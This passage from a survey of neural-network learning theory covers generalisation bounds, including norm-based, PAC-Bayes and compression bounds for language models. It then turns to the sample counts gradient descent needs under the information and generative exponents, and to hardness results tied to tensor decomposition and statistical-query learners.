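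The network's rate hardly changes with dimension, as the theorem predicts, and is faster than the guaranteed n^(−1/2). However, the target is very favourable to the network because it is itself a one-neuron network.

A further experiment trained networks of 10,000 neurons with and without the penalty. On the two-class MNIST task, the penalty reduced the path norm from 58√n to 0.27√n and the test accuracy from 98.8% to 97.8%. On two classes of CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, it raised test accuracy from 84.5% to 86.9%.

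The penalty shrinks the bound on MNIST by a factor of about 200, but the bound is still too large to be informative. E and colleagues compare values of the path norm divided by √n, which leaves out the factor 4√(2 ln(2d)), about 15. With that factor included, the bound on the gap between risk and training error is 4.1, while the loss itself cannot exceed 1/2. They also used a penalty coefficient λ ten times smaller than the theorem requires.

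The theorem applies to the network that minimises J, which is not convex in the weights. E and colleagues ran Adam, a common variant of stochastic gradient descent, for 10,000 steps, with no guarantee that it came near the minimum. The bound therefore does not solve Barron's computational problem. E and colleagues consider the most unsatisfactory weakness to be that practitioners usually train without such a penalty.

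### Weight-size bounds and ordinary training

In 2017, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained standard image networks on CIFAR-10 after replacing the labels with random ones. The networks fitted all 50,000 training labels. The same networks predicted well on new images when trained on the true labels, although no classifier can predict random labels on new images better than chance, which is 10% for ten classes. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) recounts how these results renewed interest in why networks generalise.

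The random-label experiment comes close to measuring Rademacher complexity directly. If an architecture can fit random labels, its complexity is near the maximum, and uniform convergence over all its possible weights gives no useful bound. Researchers responded by restricting their bounds to the networks that training tends to find, typically those with small weights or weights close to their starting values.

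Norm-based measures did not track generalisation reliably. Jiang and colleagues (2020) trained more than 10,000 convolutional networks with varied settings and compared over 40 complexity measures. Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026) note in *Bound to Disagree* that some norm-based measures were negatively correlated with generalisation, so networks with better scores tended to generalise worse.

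Bounds based on weight size can get worse with more data. In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) trained five-layer ReLU networks on n MNIST examples, for different values of n. They updated the weights after every example and stopped when the network classified 99% of the training set correctly by a wide margin. The test error fell as n^(−0.43), but the product of the layers' largest singular values grew in proportion to n, and two leading bounds containing that product grew at least as fast as n^0.68. At these rates, 16 times as much data cuts the test error to less than a third but increases the bounds more than sixfold. The bounds scaled better with n when each update used a larger batch.

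### Where uniform convergence fails

Nagarajan and Kolter also proved that a better measure of weight size cannot always solve the problem. Their simplest example is a linear classifier. Each input has an informative part 2yu, where y is the label (+1 or −1) and u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n. The rest is D-dimensional noise with a squared length of about 32. One step of gradient descent from zero sets the informative weights to 2nu and the noise weights to Σ_i y_i z_i, where z_i is the noise in example i.

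On a new input, the informative part contributes 4y to the output. The noise contributes a random amount with standard deviation 32√(n/D), which is about 1 for n = 1,000 and D = 1,000,000. The classifier is therefore wrong on about one new input in 26,000. The noise weights contain each training example's own noise, which adds about 32y to the output on that example and brings it to about 36y.

Reversing the sign of the noise in every training example changes the output to about 4y − 32y = −28y, so the classifier gets all of the reversed examples wrong. Yet the reversed data set is just as likely as the original, because the noise is symmetric.

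Uniform convergence requires one bound on the gap between risk and sample error that holds for every classifier in the class on all but a fraction δ of samples. Each trained classifier has its own bad sample, on which the gap is close to 1, and no small set of exceptions can contain all of these samples. The bound must therefore be close to 1, even if the class contains only the classifiers that training produces, all of which are accurate.

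A similar failure occurs in two-layer networks. Nagarajan and Kolter trained a ReLU network with 100,000 neurons to classify points in 1,000 dimensions by which of two spheres, with radii 1 and 1.1, they lay on. As the training set grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 points, the test error fell roughly as n^(−1/2). They then moved each training point to the other sphere and flipped its label. The new points had the same distribution as the originals, but the network misclassified all of them.

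This failure is consistent with the classical theorem that learning a class under every distribution requires uniform convergence, because it concerns one algorithm on one distribution. It also does not affect the bound of E and colleagues, because Nagarajan and Kolter do not rule out success with an explicit penalty. Their proof covers two-sided bounds, which limit how far the risk can lie above or below the training error. A one-sided bound would be enough in practice, but existing techniques generally give two-sided bounds.

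In the linear example, deleting the noise weights leaves a simple classifier with a good bound. Nagarajan and Kolter conjecture that trained networks similarly combine a simple function with small fluctuations specific to the training data. Later work has obtained useful numerical bounds mostly by bounding a simplified network that may lack these fluctuations.

### Counting bits instead of weights

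For a finite class of M rules, the number of examples needed grows with ln M, which treats all rules alike. We can instead give each network h a probability P(h) before seeing the data. For a loss between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ, every h then satisfies

risk ≤ training error + √([ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)]/(2n)).

If a code fixed in advance describes h in C bits, we can set P(h) = 2^(−C), and ln(1/P(h)) is about 0.69C. With 60,000 examples and δ = 0.01, the resulting compression bound guarantees a gap of at most 0.1 only if the description is at most about 1,700 bits long. For the MNIST network with 7.85 million weights, that is about one bit for every 4,600 weights.

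PAC-Bayes bounds extend this to a random network, which draws its weights from a distribution Q at each prediction. The cost ln(1/P(h)) becomes the Kullback–Leibler divergence

KL(Q‖P) = E_Q[ln(Q(h)/P(h))],

which measures how far Q has moved from the prior distribution P. For the same loss, the average risk is at most

average training error + √([KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)]/(2n)).

If a network still works when we add a lot of noise to its weights, Q can be broad and the divergence small. Dziugaite and Roy used this in 2017 to obtain a non-trivial bound for a small random network on MNIST. According to *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025), Biggs and Guedj did the same in 2022 for non-random networks, but only for a special class with one hidden layer.

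*Position* (2025), a critique of generalisation measures, finds that most of the value of a leading compression bound comes from the training error that compression introduces. The divergence term barely changes with the size of the training set. So even though the bound gives a good value, it may reflect the compression scheme more than it explains why the original network generalises.

Bazinet and colleagues found a way back to the original network. They train a simpler surrogate that has a good bound, and count how often the two networks disagree on fresh unlabelled inputs. The original's error rate is at most the surrogate's plus the rate of disagreement. They applied this to a convolutional network on MNIST and a larger one, ResNet18, on CIFAR-10. The bounded quantity is the unmodified network's error rate on new images, with 99% confidence:

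| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Measured test error | 0.50% | 5.84% |
| Weight-size bound | 3.14 × 10^8 % | 3.80 × 10^21 % |
| Compressed surrogate | 3.45% | 35.06% |
| PAC-Bayes surrogate | 4.83% | 28.13% |
| Surrogate trained on a random subset | 1.79% | 17.36% |

The best results come from the least theoretical method, which trains a surrogate on a random subset of the data and tests it on the remaining labelled examples. Its bound is the test result plus a margin for chance. Anyone with 10,000 fresh labelled images could test the original network directly and, with 99% confidence, bound its error rate at about 1.5 percentage points above the measured rate. The compressed and PAC-Bayes surrogates also depend heavily on held-out data, since Bazinet and colleagues pretrained them on 20% to 70% of the training set and computed the bounds on the rest.

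### Language models

Language models predict the next token, a word or piece of a word. They have hundreds of times more parameters than training documents, but about 20 training tokens per parameter if their developers divide computing power optimally between size and data. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, therefore treat each token as an example. Their complexity measure c is approximately

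(parameters per token) × (bits per parameter) × ln 2,

and their limit on the gap is

c ln V + √(2c) + Σ√c + the loss from rounding the weights,

where V is the number of possible tokens and Σ measures how much the loss varies between tokens. The term √(2c) is the cost of mixing in a little uniform guessing, which keeps the loss finite.

For 50,000 possible tokens and 3 bits per parameter, Finzi and colleagues estimate a gap of 1.8 nats per token (a nat is a unit of information, about 1.44 bits). Adding a training loss of about 2 nats gives a bound of 3.8, while random guessing has a loss of about 11. A loss of 3.8 nats corresponds to an even choice among 45 tokens, and a loss of 2 to a choice among about 7. They evaluated the bound on the Pythia family with 4-bit weights and found that it improved with model size.

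The bound applies to the expected loss of the rounded and smoothed model when we keep the contexts from the training text and resample only the next token, so it doesn't cover new documents.

Other bounds for language models are close to trivial. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) bounds the loss of GPT-2 Small at 14.84 bits per token, while the measured loss is 7.37 and random guessing gives 15.62. This bound requires a calibration sample of 200,000. With a sample of 32,000, the bound is 20.11 bits, which is higher than the loss from random guessing.

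The strongest numerical bounds are for fine-tuning, where the penalty covers only the change to an existing model. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, start with Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters. They first train a large update by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. They then train a second copy of the model to imitate the result with a tiny update, and round each number in that update to one of five levels. The search can use any number of parameters, because the compression bound depends only on the final description. Judging from the size of the penalty on the mathematics problems, that description takes about a kilobyte.

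Zhu and colleagues bound the compressed model's expected accuracy on new prompts from the training distribution, with 95% confidence. They do so for mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, using 439,000 to 2.5 million prompts for each. The guaranteed accuracy is 9 to 51 percentage points above the base model's accuracy and 6 to 11 points below the compressed model's measured accuracy. The theorem assumes that the base model was fixed before the prompts were drawn. This is hard to verify for public data sets, which the base model may have been trained on.

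## 2017 to 2026: sample counts for networks trained by gradient descent

Ordinary training uses gradient descent, which starts from random weights and repeatedly moves them a short way in the direction that lowers the training error fastest. NN-LIFT, the tensor method of Janzamin and colleagues, never adjusts the first-layer weights to lower the training error. Its guarantee doesn't carry over to gradient descent, which can stop at a poor local minimum even when the data contain enough information to identify the target. A theorem about gradient descent has to account for how the weights change during training.

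### A tensor start and a gradient finish

In *Recovery Guarantees for One-hidden-layer Neural Networks*, Zhong and colleagues (2017) start gradient descent close to the target weights, which avoids the harder problem of analyzing descent from far away. They assume standard normal inputs, noiseless labels, and a target with k ≤ d neurons whose weight vectors are linearly independent. A tensor method gives a rough estimate of the weights, and gradient descent on the squared training error refines it.

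The refinement works because the training error curves upwards in every direction near the true weights. Each step there shrinks the distance to the true weights by at least a constant factor. The proof gives every step a fresh batch of examples, whose size is d times factors for k and the conditioning. An extra decimal place of accuracy then costs a fixed number of extra batches, and the total is

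n ≥ d log(1/ε) · poly(log d, k, λ),

where ε is the relative error in the weight matrix and λ measures conditioning. Janzamin and colleagues needed a number of examples proportional to d³/ε². The factor 1/ε² disappears because the tensor step only has to land in the right neighbourhood. The power of d falls because Zhong and colleagues first find the k-dimensional space that contains the weight vectors, using a d × d matrix of averages. They then estimate a tensor inside that space, which has k³ entries instead of d³.

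λ is the product of the weight matrix's k singular values, divided by s_min^k. It equals 1 for perpendicular weight vectors of equal length but can grow exponentially with k. If the singular values are evenly spaced between 1 and 2, λ is about 6.6 for five neurons and about 2 × 10^8 for fifty. The sample count is therefore linear in d, but polynomial in k only for networks whose λ stays small.

Simulations with five neurons and singular values spaced in this way support the linear dependence on d. For dimensions from 10 to 100 and up to 10,000 examples, the smallest sample that always gave weights within 1% of the truth was roughly proportional to d. The simulations used the squared ReLU, max(0, z)², because the convergence theorem requires a smooth activation, which the ReLU is not. They reused the same data at every step without difficulty, although the proof does not allow it.

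Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2018), in *Learning One-hidden-layer ReLU Networks via Gradient Descent*, extended the result to ReLUs, noisy labels and repeated use of the data. Their output weights all equal 1. From a good enough start, the squared error in the weights falls to a level of order

λ²κ⁴k⁵ · (d log n)/n,

where κ = s_max/s_min, and where a factor for the noise and the size of the weights is left out. An error of ε in this sense therefore needs n to grow like 1/ε. Their summary of the sample complexity has only log(1/ε), which counts the optimisation steps but not this remaining error.

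The theorem also requires n to be at least of order λ⁴κ¹⁰k⁹d. For five neurons in ten dimensions, with singular values evenly spaced from 1 to 2, that product is about 4 × 10^13. In a noise-free simulation of the same size, with κ = 2, gradient descent converged with 5,000 examples. The proved dependence on d matches the experiments, but the dependence on k and the conditioning is probably very loose.

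In both groups' experiments, gradient descent with known output weights also converged from random first-layer weights, though more slowly than from the tensor initialization. Zhong and colleagues found that it failed to converge when both layers started at random.

### Changing the loss

Ge, Lee and Ma (2017), in *Learning One-hidden-layer Neural Networks with Landscape Design*, worked out why the squared loss is difficult. Their formula uses the Hermite polynomials, scaled to have mean square 1 under a standard normal input:

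h₁(z) = z, h₂(z) = (z² − 1)/√2, h₃(z) = (z³ − 3z)/√6, and so on.

Different Hermite polynomials are uncorrelated, and any reasonable activation is a sum of them with coefficients c_j = E[σ(z)h_j(z)]. Let the target have weight vectors w*_i and output weights a*_i, and let all weight vectors have length 1. The risk of a trained network is then

Σ_j c_j² ‖Σ_i a*_i (w*_i)^⊗j − Σ_i a_i (w_i)^⊗j‖² + constant,

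where w^⊗j is the tensor of all products of j entries of w. Minimising the squared loss thus means decomposing tensors of every order at once, with the same vectors.

In simulations by Ge, Lee and Ma, the target had ReLU neurons with perpendicular weight vectors, and the labels had no noise. Stochastic gradient descent still failed to reach zero test error, even with new examples at every step, so the obstacle was the shape of the loss, not a lack of data. When they changed the trained network's activation to keep only the terms with j = 2 and j = 4, gradient descent found the target, though they had no proof that it always would.

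They did obtain a proof for a more elaborate loss. For perpendicular target vectors, its main term is

Σ_i a*_i Σ_{j≠l} (w*_i · w_j)² (w*_i · w_l)²,

which is zero when no target neuron overlaps with two learned neurons. The learner does not know the w*_i, but for Gaussian inputs it can estimate this sum by averaging the labels multiplied by a fourth-degree polynomial in x. The main term develops bad local minima when the largest output weight is more than twice the smallest. Ge, Lee and Ma therefore add a reward for lining up each learned vector with a single target neuron, and a penalty that keeps its length near 1.

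Every local minimum of the resulting loss gives the correct weight vectors, up to their order, their signs and a small error in length. The theorem assumes positive output weights and linearly independent weight vectors, and its sample count is a polynomial in d and 1/ε with unstated exponents. The labels enter only through fourth-order averages, so the method is close to tensor decomposition by gradient descent, and we can infer little from it about training on the ordinary loss.

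### Very wide networks

Ge, Lee and Ma note that bad local minima seem to cause less trouble when the trained network has many more neurons than the target. When the number of neurons is extremely large, theorists can analyse training completely. In a network with m neurons and output weights of ±1/√m, moving every weight vector by about 1/√m can change the output by order 1, because the m small effects can add up. For very large m, the network can therefore fit the data while each neuron's weights barely change.

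Over such short distances the output is almost a linear function of the weights. Training then reduces to least squares on a fixed set of features, which is a convex problem. The predictions are those of a kernel method, in which the similarity of two inputs x and x′ is

K(x, x′) = (x · x′) · E_w[σ′(w · x) σ′(w · x′)],

with the average taken over the random starting weights (and only the first layer trained). Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler named this the neural tangent kernel in 2018. As long as the matrix H of similarities between training inputs is invertible, gradient descent reaches zero training error from a random start.

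The kernel also gives a risk bound. Arora, Du and colleagues proved in 2019 that, for inputs of length 1 and a loss with slope at most 1, the risk of a wide enough network is at most about

√(2 yᵀH⁻¹y / n),

where y is the list of training labels. For a target (β · x)^p with p even, they show that √(yᵀH⁻¹y) is at most 3p|β|^p. An input of length 1 has coordinates of size about 1/√d, so β must have length about √d for the target to have values of order 1. The bound then needs n to grow like d^p. This is polynomial for any fixed degree p, but a target of degree four already needs around d⁴ examples.

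This sample requirement is a real limitation of kernel methods. A kernel predictor has the form Σ_i b_i K(x_i, x), a combination of n functions that depend on the training inputs but not on the labels, so Barron's argument about functions fixed in advance applies. Suppose the target is h₃(w · x) for an unknown direction w and Gaussian inputs. As w varies, these targets span a space of dimension d(d + 1)(d + 2)/6, which is 171,700 at d = 100. The n functions can cover only n of those dimensions. Averaged over w, the method can explain at most about n/171,700 of the target's variance, plus 3% from a small subspace that is easier to cover. With 10,000 examples the limit is 9%, and explaining half the variance takes more than 80,000 examples.

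A network can do better than this only through feature learning, in which its neurons turn towards w during training. The wide-network analysis excludes this movement.

### The information exponent

The amount of data gradient descent needs to find one direction depends on the target function. *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference* (Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath, 2020) studied the simplest version of the problem. The target is σ(w* · x) with Gaussian inputs. The learner knows σ and trains a single neuron of the same form, using each example for only one step.

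If m = w · w* is the correlation between the learned and the true direction, the loss is

2 Σ_j c_j² (1 − m^j) + noise.

This is Ge, Lee and Ma's formula for a single neuron. A random direction in d dimensions has a correlation m of only about 1/√d with w*. When m is this small, its lowest power dominates, so the important term is the one with the smallest j ≥ 1 for which c_j ≠ 0. Ben Arous and colleagues call this j the information exponent, written ℓ here.

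The sample count follows from a short calculation. With step size δ, each step raises m by about (δ/d)m^(ℓ−1). For ℓ ≥ 3, starting from 1/√d, m takes about d^(ℓ/2)/δ steps to reach a constant size. Random errors from n examples add up to about δ√n/d, which exceeds the initial correlation unless δ is at most about √(d/n). Substituting this largest δ into the step count gives n ≈ d^(ℓ−1).

The theorems confirm this up to logarithms. About d examples are enough for ℓ = 1, the threshold for ℓ = 2 lies between d log d and d log² d, and the threshold for ℓ ≥ 3 is d^(ℓ−1). With fewer examples and a suitably small step size, the correlation stays near zero. The proof that training succeeds assumes that the correlation starts positive, as it does for half of all random starts. When ℓ is odd, the correlation drifts towards zero if it starts negative.

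The ReLU and the logistic sigmoid have information exponent 1, while z² and |z| have exponent 2. Subtracting a linear term from the target can raise its exponent. The function z³ has exponent 1 because it has a linear part (E[z³ · z] = 3), but z³ − 3z is a multiple of h₃ and has exponent 3. In 3,000 dimensions, d² is 9 million.

Ben Arous and colleagues simulated both functions in 3,000 dimensions with 90 million examples. The learner found the direction far sooner with z³ than with z³ − 3z. With z³ − 3z, it used almost all the data to reach a noticeable correlation and then converged quickly. For this function, 1.5 million examples were enough when the learner started at a correlation of 0.5.

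A learner with the wrong activation can fail in other ways. If the target is z² − 1 and the learner fits a linear neuron, the loss is the same in every direction and the weights move at random. For some combinations of h₂ and h₄, the neuron quickly reaches a correlation of about 0.71 and stays there for any polynomial number of training steps.

### Transforming the labels

The information exponent describes learning that uses the labels y only through averages of the form E[y φ(x)], where φ is a function of the input x. The gradient of the squared loss uses the labels this way. Damian, Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues (2024), in *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Gaussian Single-Index Models*, asked how much a learner gains by first replacing y with a function T(y).

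The cubic Hermite polynomial shows the gain. Let y = z³ − 3z with z = w* · x. The plain average of yx is zero, because y has no linear part. But y − 2 = (z + 1)²(z − 2), so y exceeds 2 exactly when z exceeds 2, and by symmetry y is below −2 exactly when z is below −2. Set T(y) to +1 above 2, −1 below −2, and 0 in between. Then

E[T(y) x] = E[|z|; |z| > 2] · w* ≈ 0.108 w*,

and a simple average points in the right direction. The random error in this average has length about √(0.0455 d/n), so a correlation of 0.9 takes about 17d examples. In 3,000 dimensions that is 50,000.

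For this one target, the sample counts are as follows. The table leaves out constants and logarithms, except for the 1/6 and the 17.

| Method | Growth with d | At d = 3,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Any fixed kernel | d³/6 | 4.5 × 10^9 |
| One pass of gradient descent, squared loss | d² | 9 × 10^6 |
| Best use of averages E[y φ(x)] | d^(3/2) | 1.6 × 10^5 |
| Average of T(y)x | 17d | 5 × 10^4 |

The generative exponent g is the smallest information exponent that any transformation T can achieve. Equivalently, it is the smallest j ≥ 1 for which the average of h_j(z) among examples with the same label y depends on y. It is 1 for the cubic above and never exceeds ℓ, but it can be finite even when ℓ is infinite. For example, if y = zξ, where ξ is independent standard normal noise, the mean label is zero at every input, so ℓ is infinite. But y² has mean z² at each input, and g = 2.

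Damian, Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that finds the direction from about d^max(1, g/2) examples, and they prove matching lower bounds for broad classes of efficient algorithms. Exhaustive search needs only about d examples whatever g is, so when g exceeds 2, algorithms in these classes need more examples than exhaustive search does. Every value of g occurs for some target, even among smooth bounded functions, but the common activations all have g at most 2.

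Gradient descent can benefit from label transformations without anyone choosing T. A step on the example (x, y) shifts the network's output at x by an amount proportional to y. A later step on the same example multiplies this shifted output by other terms that contain y, which produces y² and higher powers. Several papers from 2024 used this effect to show that gradient descent with reused examples can learn at a rate set by g instead of ℓ. Using a loss other than the squared loss also transforms the labels, because the gradient of such a loss is a nonlinear function of y.

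A small generative exponent is weaker evidence that learning is easy when the labels are very noisy. *A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps* (2026) shows that, even when g is favourable, strong noise can open a large gap between the number of samples needed to learn at all and the number needed to learn efficiently. The same mechanism affects sums of several neurons, where the difficulty is telling the neurons apart.

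### Several directions at once

A two-layer network with k neurons depends on the input through at most k directions. *The Generative Leap* (Damian, Lee and Bruna, 2025) extended the generative exponent to targets that depend on r directions, with r fixed as d grows.

A learner can find these directions in stages. If y = z₁ + z₁z₂, where z₁ and z₂ are the inputs along two perpendicular unknown directions, the average of yx over the examples gives the direction of z₁. Once the learner can compute z₁, the average of y z₁ x gives the direction of z₂. At each stage, the learner may use any function of the label and the inputs along the directions it has already found, and the stage's exponent is the lowest degree of Hermite polynomial that reveals a new direction. The generative leap exponent g is the largest of these exponents.

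To recover the r-dimensional space to within an error of ε, their algorithm needs

n ≥ C · (d^(g/2)/ε + d/ε²)

examples, where C depends on the target but not on d. Their lower bound shows that low-degree polynomial methods cannot improve the power of d. The algorithm finds eigenvectors of a d × d matrix built from pairs of different examples, so it is not gradient descent.

Damian, Lee and Bruna prove that g ≤ 2 for every polynomial and every ReLU network, whatever its depth and biases. About d examples are therefore enough to find the relevant directions of a fixed ReLU network. By contrast, the parity sign(z₁z₂⋯z_r) has g = r, so a parity of eight directions would require about d⁴ examples. Almost every linear change of the r coordinates brings g down to 2 or less. If the change is very slight, though, the signal would presumably be weak and C large.

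The constant C hides the dependence on the number of directions. One of their examples is

y = z₁² + … + z_(r−1)² + sign(z₁z₂⋯z_r).

The squares quickly reveal the space that contains the first r − 1 directions, but not the individual directions, because a sum of squares is unchanged by any rotation within that space. The learner needs the right rotation to use the sign term, and Damian, Lee and Bruna conjecture that the sample count grows at least like d · exp(r). Fitting the target within the recovered space can require additional samples, exponentially many in r.

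*Neural Networks Learn Generic Multi-Index Models Near Information-Theoretic Limit* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves a nearly linear sample count for a two-layer network. The target is a polynomial of fixed degree in r directions, the inputs are Gaussian and the labels have no noise. Gradient descent trains the first layer from small random weights, stops, and then trains the output weights on fresh data with new random biases.

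Early in training the network's output is close to zero, so the neurons hardly affect one another. Each step then multiplies every weight vector by approximately the same matrix,

M = (1/n) Σ_i ℓ_i x_i x_iᵀ,

where ℓ_i is the derivative of the loss on example i when the network outputs zero. Repeated multiplication by a matrix is power iteration, the procedure that NN-LIFT applies to its tensor. The relevant directions have eigenvalues between 1/κ and 1, where κ is now the ratio of the largest to the smallest, and sampling noise contributes eigenvalues of about √(d/n).

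After T steps, a random starting vector retains a component of at least κ^(−T)/√d along each relevant direction, against noise of (d/n)^(T/2). The signal wins if

n ≥ κ² d^(1 + 1/T).

A single step therefore needs about d² examples, as in earlier work, and more steps bring the exponent closer to 1. But too many steps turn all the neurons towards the strongest direction and lose the others, so the result also requires n ≥ T²κ^(2T) d log d, where T is the number of steps. The best compromise is about √(log d/log κ) steps, and training of the first layer must stop at the right time.

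The resulting sample count is d^(1+o(1)), so the exponent approaches 1 as d grows, but slowly. Apart from logarithms and constants, the formula is d to the power 1 + 2√(log κ/log d). With κ = 2, the exponent is 1.63 at d = 1,000 and 1.45 at d = 1,000,000. The width in the theorem is far larger, about 10^29 neurons at d = 1,000 for a quadratic target with κ = 2, squared loss and a favourable activation.

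Their simulations needed only four neurons. The target was proportional to x₁² + x₂²/2, which has κ = 2, and the optimiser was Adam. They searched for the smallest α between 1.1 and 1.8 such that d^α examples gave a small test error, and found that α fell towards 1 as d increased. This supports the predicted trend, although the search could not have found an exponent below 1.1.

The theorem also requires M to reveal all r directions at once, which excludes targets whose directions a learner must discover in stages. Whether M meets this requirement depends on the loss. For example, the target h₄(x₁) + h₄(x₂) has information exponent 4 and generative exponent 2. The squared loss gives no second-order signal for this target, but the Huber loss, which grows linearly for large errors, does.

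More precise thresholds are available for weaker goals. *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Montanari and a co-author, 2026) lets the sample count n and the input dimension d grow in proportion, with the numbers of neurons and target directions fixed. It derives the ratio n/d at which gradient descent on a two-layer network starts to learn features that can't be detected in the early gradients. The threshold depends on the loss, the activation, the width and the starting weights, and corresponds to a change in the eigenvalues of the training error's Hessian after the early phase of training. This result concerns partial correlation with some of the directions, whereas Zhang, Wang and colleagues obtain a small risk for the whole target, but with a less exact sample count and a modified training procedure.

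### When the number of neurons grows with the dimension

All the results for several directions assume that the number of directions k stays fixed while the dimension d goes to infinity. A network with 50 neurons in 100 dimensions is better described by letting k grow in proportion to d, and most of the precise answers in that regime come from statistical physics.

*Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks* (2026) considers the best possible learner, with no limit on computation. Each example makes weights that resemble the target's more plausible. The calculation balances this effect against the low probability that random weights resemble the target's, which falls further as the number of weights grows. With too few examples per weight, the best estimate is no better than a random guess.

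For one hidden layer, learning begins at about d/v² examples, where d is the input dimension and v is the largest output weight, with the output weights scaled so that their squares sum to 1. If all k output weights are equal, v² is 1/k and the threshold is about kd, the number of first-layer weights. With k proportional to d, this is of order d². A single dominant neuron would become learnable from about d examples, far fewer than the rest need. With a second hidden layer, the threshold is again of order kd, where k is the width of the first hidden layer, but it no longer depends on the output weights, and the learner suddenly acquires many features at once.

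These thresholds give the amount of data an ideal learner needs, and gradient descent may need more. The sample counts in the proved guarantees for gradient descent are far larger. For k = 50 and d = 100, kd is 5,000, while the expression λ⁴κ¹⁰k⁹d from the theorem of Zhang, Yu and colleagues is above 10^53 if the singular values are evenly spaced between 1 and 2, mostly because of λ. Zheng's 2026 bound remains polynomial when k grows with d, but it applies to a moment method, not gradient descent.

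## 2018 to 2026: proofs that some networks cannot be learned efficiently

Suppose the labels follow a wave along an unknown direction w. The inputs x are Gaussian in 100 dimensions, w is a unit vector, and the label of x is φ(20 w·x) plus a little noise, where φ is a triangle wave that rises and falls between −1/4 and 1/4 once per unit. Li, Zadik and Zampetakis (2024) show in *On the Hardness of Learning One Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that a two-layer ReLU network can match such a wave exactly over any bounded range. With 402 neurons, it matches the wave for all but about one input in 1.7 million.

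About 500 examples are enough to identify w closely. An unrelated direction predicts the label to within 0.05 on only 19% of examples, so 500 examples almost certainly rule out every seriously wrong direction on a grid fine enough to contain a good one. But that grid has about 10^360 directions, and near misses don't help narrow the search, because even when a guess is only 3 degrees away from w, the correlation between its predictions and the labels is below one billionth.

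The data therefore contain the answer, and the only difficulty is finding it efficiently. Nobody can yet prove without assumptions that every efficient algorithm fails on such a problem, because the proof would also show that P ≠ NP. The known theorems either assume that some other problem is hard or cover only certain kinds of algorithms. Most of these theorems apply to Gaussian inputs, whereas the NP-hardness proofs rely on specially built data sets.

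### Too many neurons for a third-order tensor

Mondelli and Montanari (2018), in *On the Connection Between Learning Two-Layer Neural Networks and Tensor Decomposition*, start from the problem that NN-LIFT has to solve, which is to recover weight vectors from the tensor

T = Σ_j w_j ⊗ w_j ⊗ w_j.

When the w_j are k random unit vectors in d dimensions, T determines them as long as k is below about d², but the best known efficient algorithms stop working near k = d^(3/2). Mondelli and Montanari conjecture that if k is at least d^(3/2+δ) for some fixed δ > 0, no polynomial-time algorithm can output k unit vectors of which even one has a noticeable correlation with any w_j.

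The theorem concerns a noiseless target Σ_j σ(w_j·x) with Gaussian inputs, random weight vectors whose sum is close to zero, and a cubic activation σ(z) = c₀ + c₁z + c₃z³. The number of neurons k lies between d^(3/2+δ) and d^(2−δ), where d is the input dimension. For small δ, this means roughly 1,000 to 10,000 neurons at d = 100. If the conjecture holds, every polynomial-time algorithm that outputs a network of the same form has a risk close to the variance of the labels, which is the risk of always predicting their mean. More data would not help, because the result holds even if the algorithm can compute exact expectations.

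The proof has two steps. First, anyone who has T can calculate the label of any input. Applying T to x three times gives the cubic part of the target. Summing the entries of T whose last two indices are equal gives Σ_j w_j, because each w_j has length 1, and this supplies the linear part. A learner that recovered weight vectors from examples could therefore decompose T by using examples generated from T. Second, Mondelli and Montanari show that a network whose weight vectors are all nearly uncorrelated with the true ones predicts no better than the mean.

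The theorem depends on restricting the learner to networks of the same form as the target. Without that restriction, the learner could predict the labels by linear regression, because the target is a cubic polynomial in d variables. At d = 100 the polynomial has 176,851 coefficients, and regression finds them exactly from about that many noiseless examples. The theorem therefore shows only that the neurons are hard to recover.

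NN-LIFT has to recover the neurons, so if the conjecture is true, no better decomposition algorithm could extend its third-order version beyond about d^(3/2) random neurons. The sixth-order version might exceed this limit for other activations, but not for a cubic, whose sixth derivative is zero.

Mondelli and Montanari also ran stochastic gradient descent on five million examples in 50 dimensions, with a tanh activation and 50, 350 or 2,500 neurons. Both the prediction error and the error in the weights increased with the number of neurons, and the network predicted well only when it had learned the weights.

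In 2018 the main support for the conjecture was that nobody had found a better algorithm. Wein (2022), in *Average-Case Complexity of Tensor Decomposition for Low-Degree Polynomials*, added a proof for algorithms whose output is a polynomial in the entries of T, which include many methods based on eigenvectors. In Wein's version the components have entries of ±1 and one component is slightly larger than the rest. Polynomials of degree about log d recover the larger component almost perfectly when k grows more slowly than d^(3/2), but when k grows faster, even polynomials of degree d^c, for some constant c > 0, do no better than guessing zero.

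In Wein's setting, the equal-sized components contribute only whole numbers to T, so the fractional parts of the entries immediately reveal the larger component. Adding a little noise makes this method fail. The result is therefore evidence about algorithms that tolerate noise, and a method that fails under noise could still exist.

### Learners that see only averages

A statistical-query (SQ) algorithm submits a function q(x, y) and receives the average E[q(x, y)] to within a tolerance τ, without access to individual examples. Answering one query from data takes about 1/τ² examples. A correlational statistical-query (CSQ) algorithm can query only averages of the form E[y g(x)].

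Gradient descent on the squared loss fits the correlational model, in which a learner uses the labels only through averages of the label times a function of the input. NN-LIFT fits it too, because its tensor, Fourier step and final regression all use the labels this way. The information exponent measures how hard a target is for these learners.

Nearly uncorrelated targets are hard for learners that can only query the target's correlation with a chosen function g, with answers accurate to within τ. Suppose there are M possible targets, each with mean square 1 and no correlation with the others. If g also has mean square 1, the squares of its correlations with the targets sum to at most 1, so at most 1/τ² targets have a correlation above τ in absolute value. For all the others, 0 is an acceptable answer, so that answer rules out at most 1/τ² targets. The learner therefore needs about Mτ² queries.

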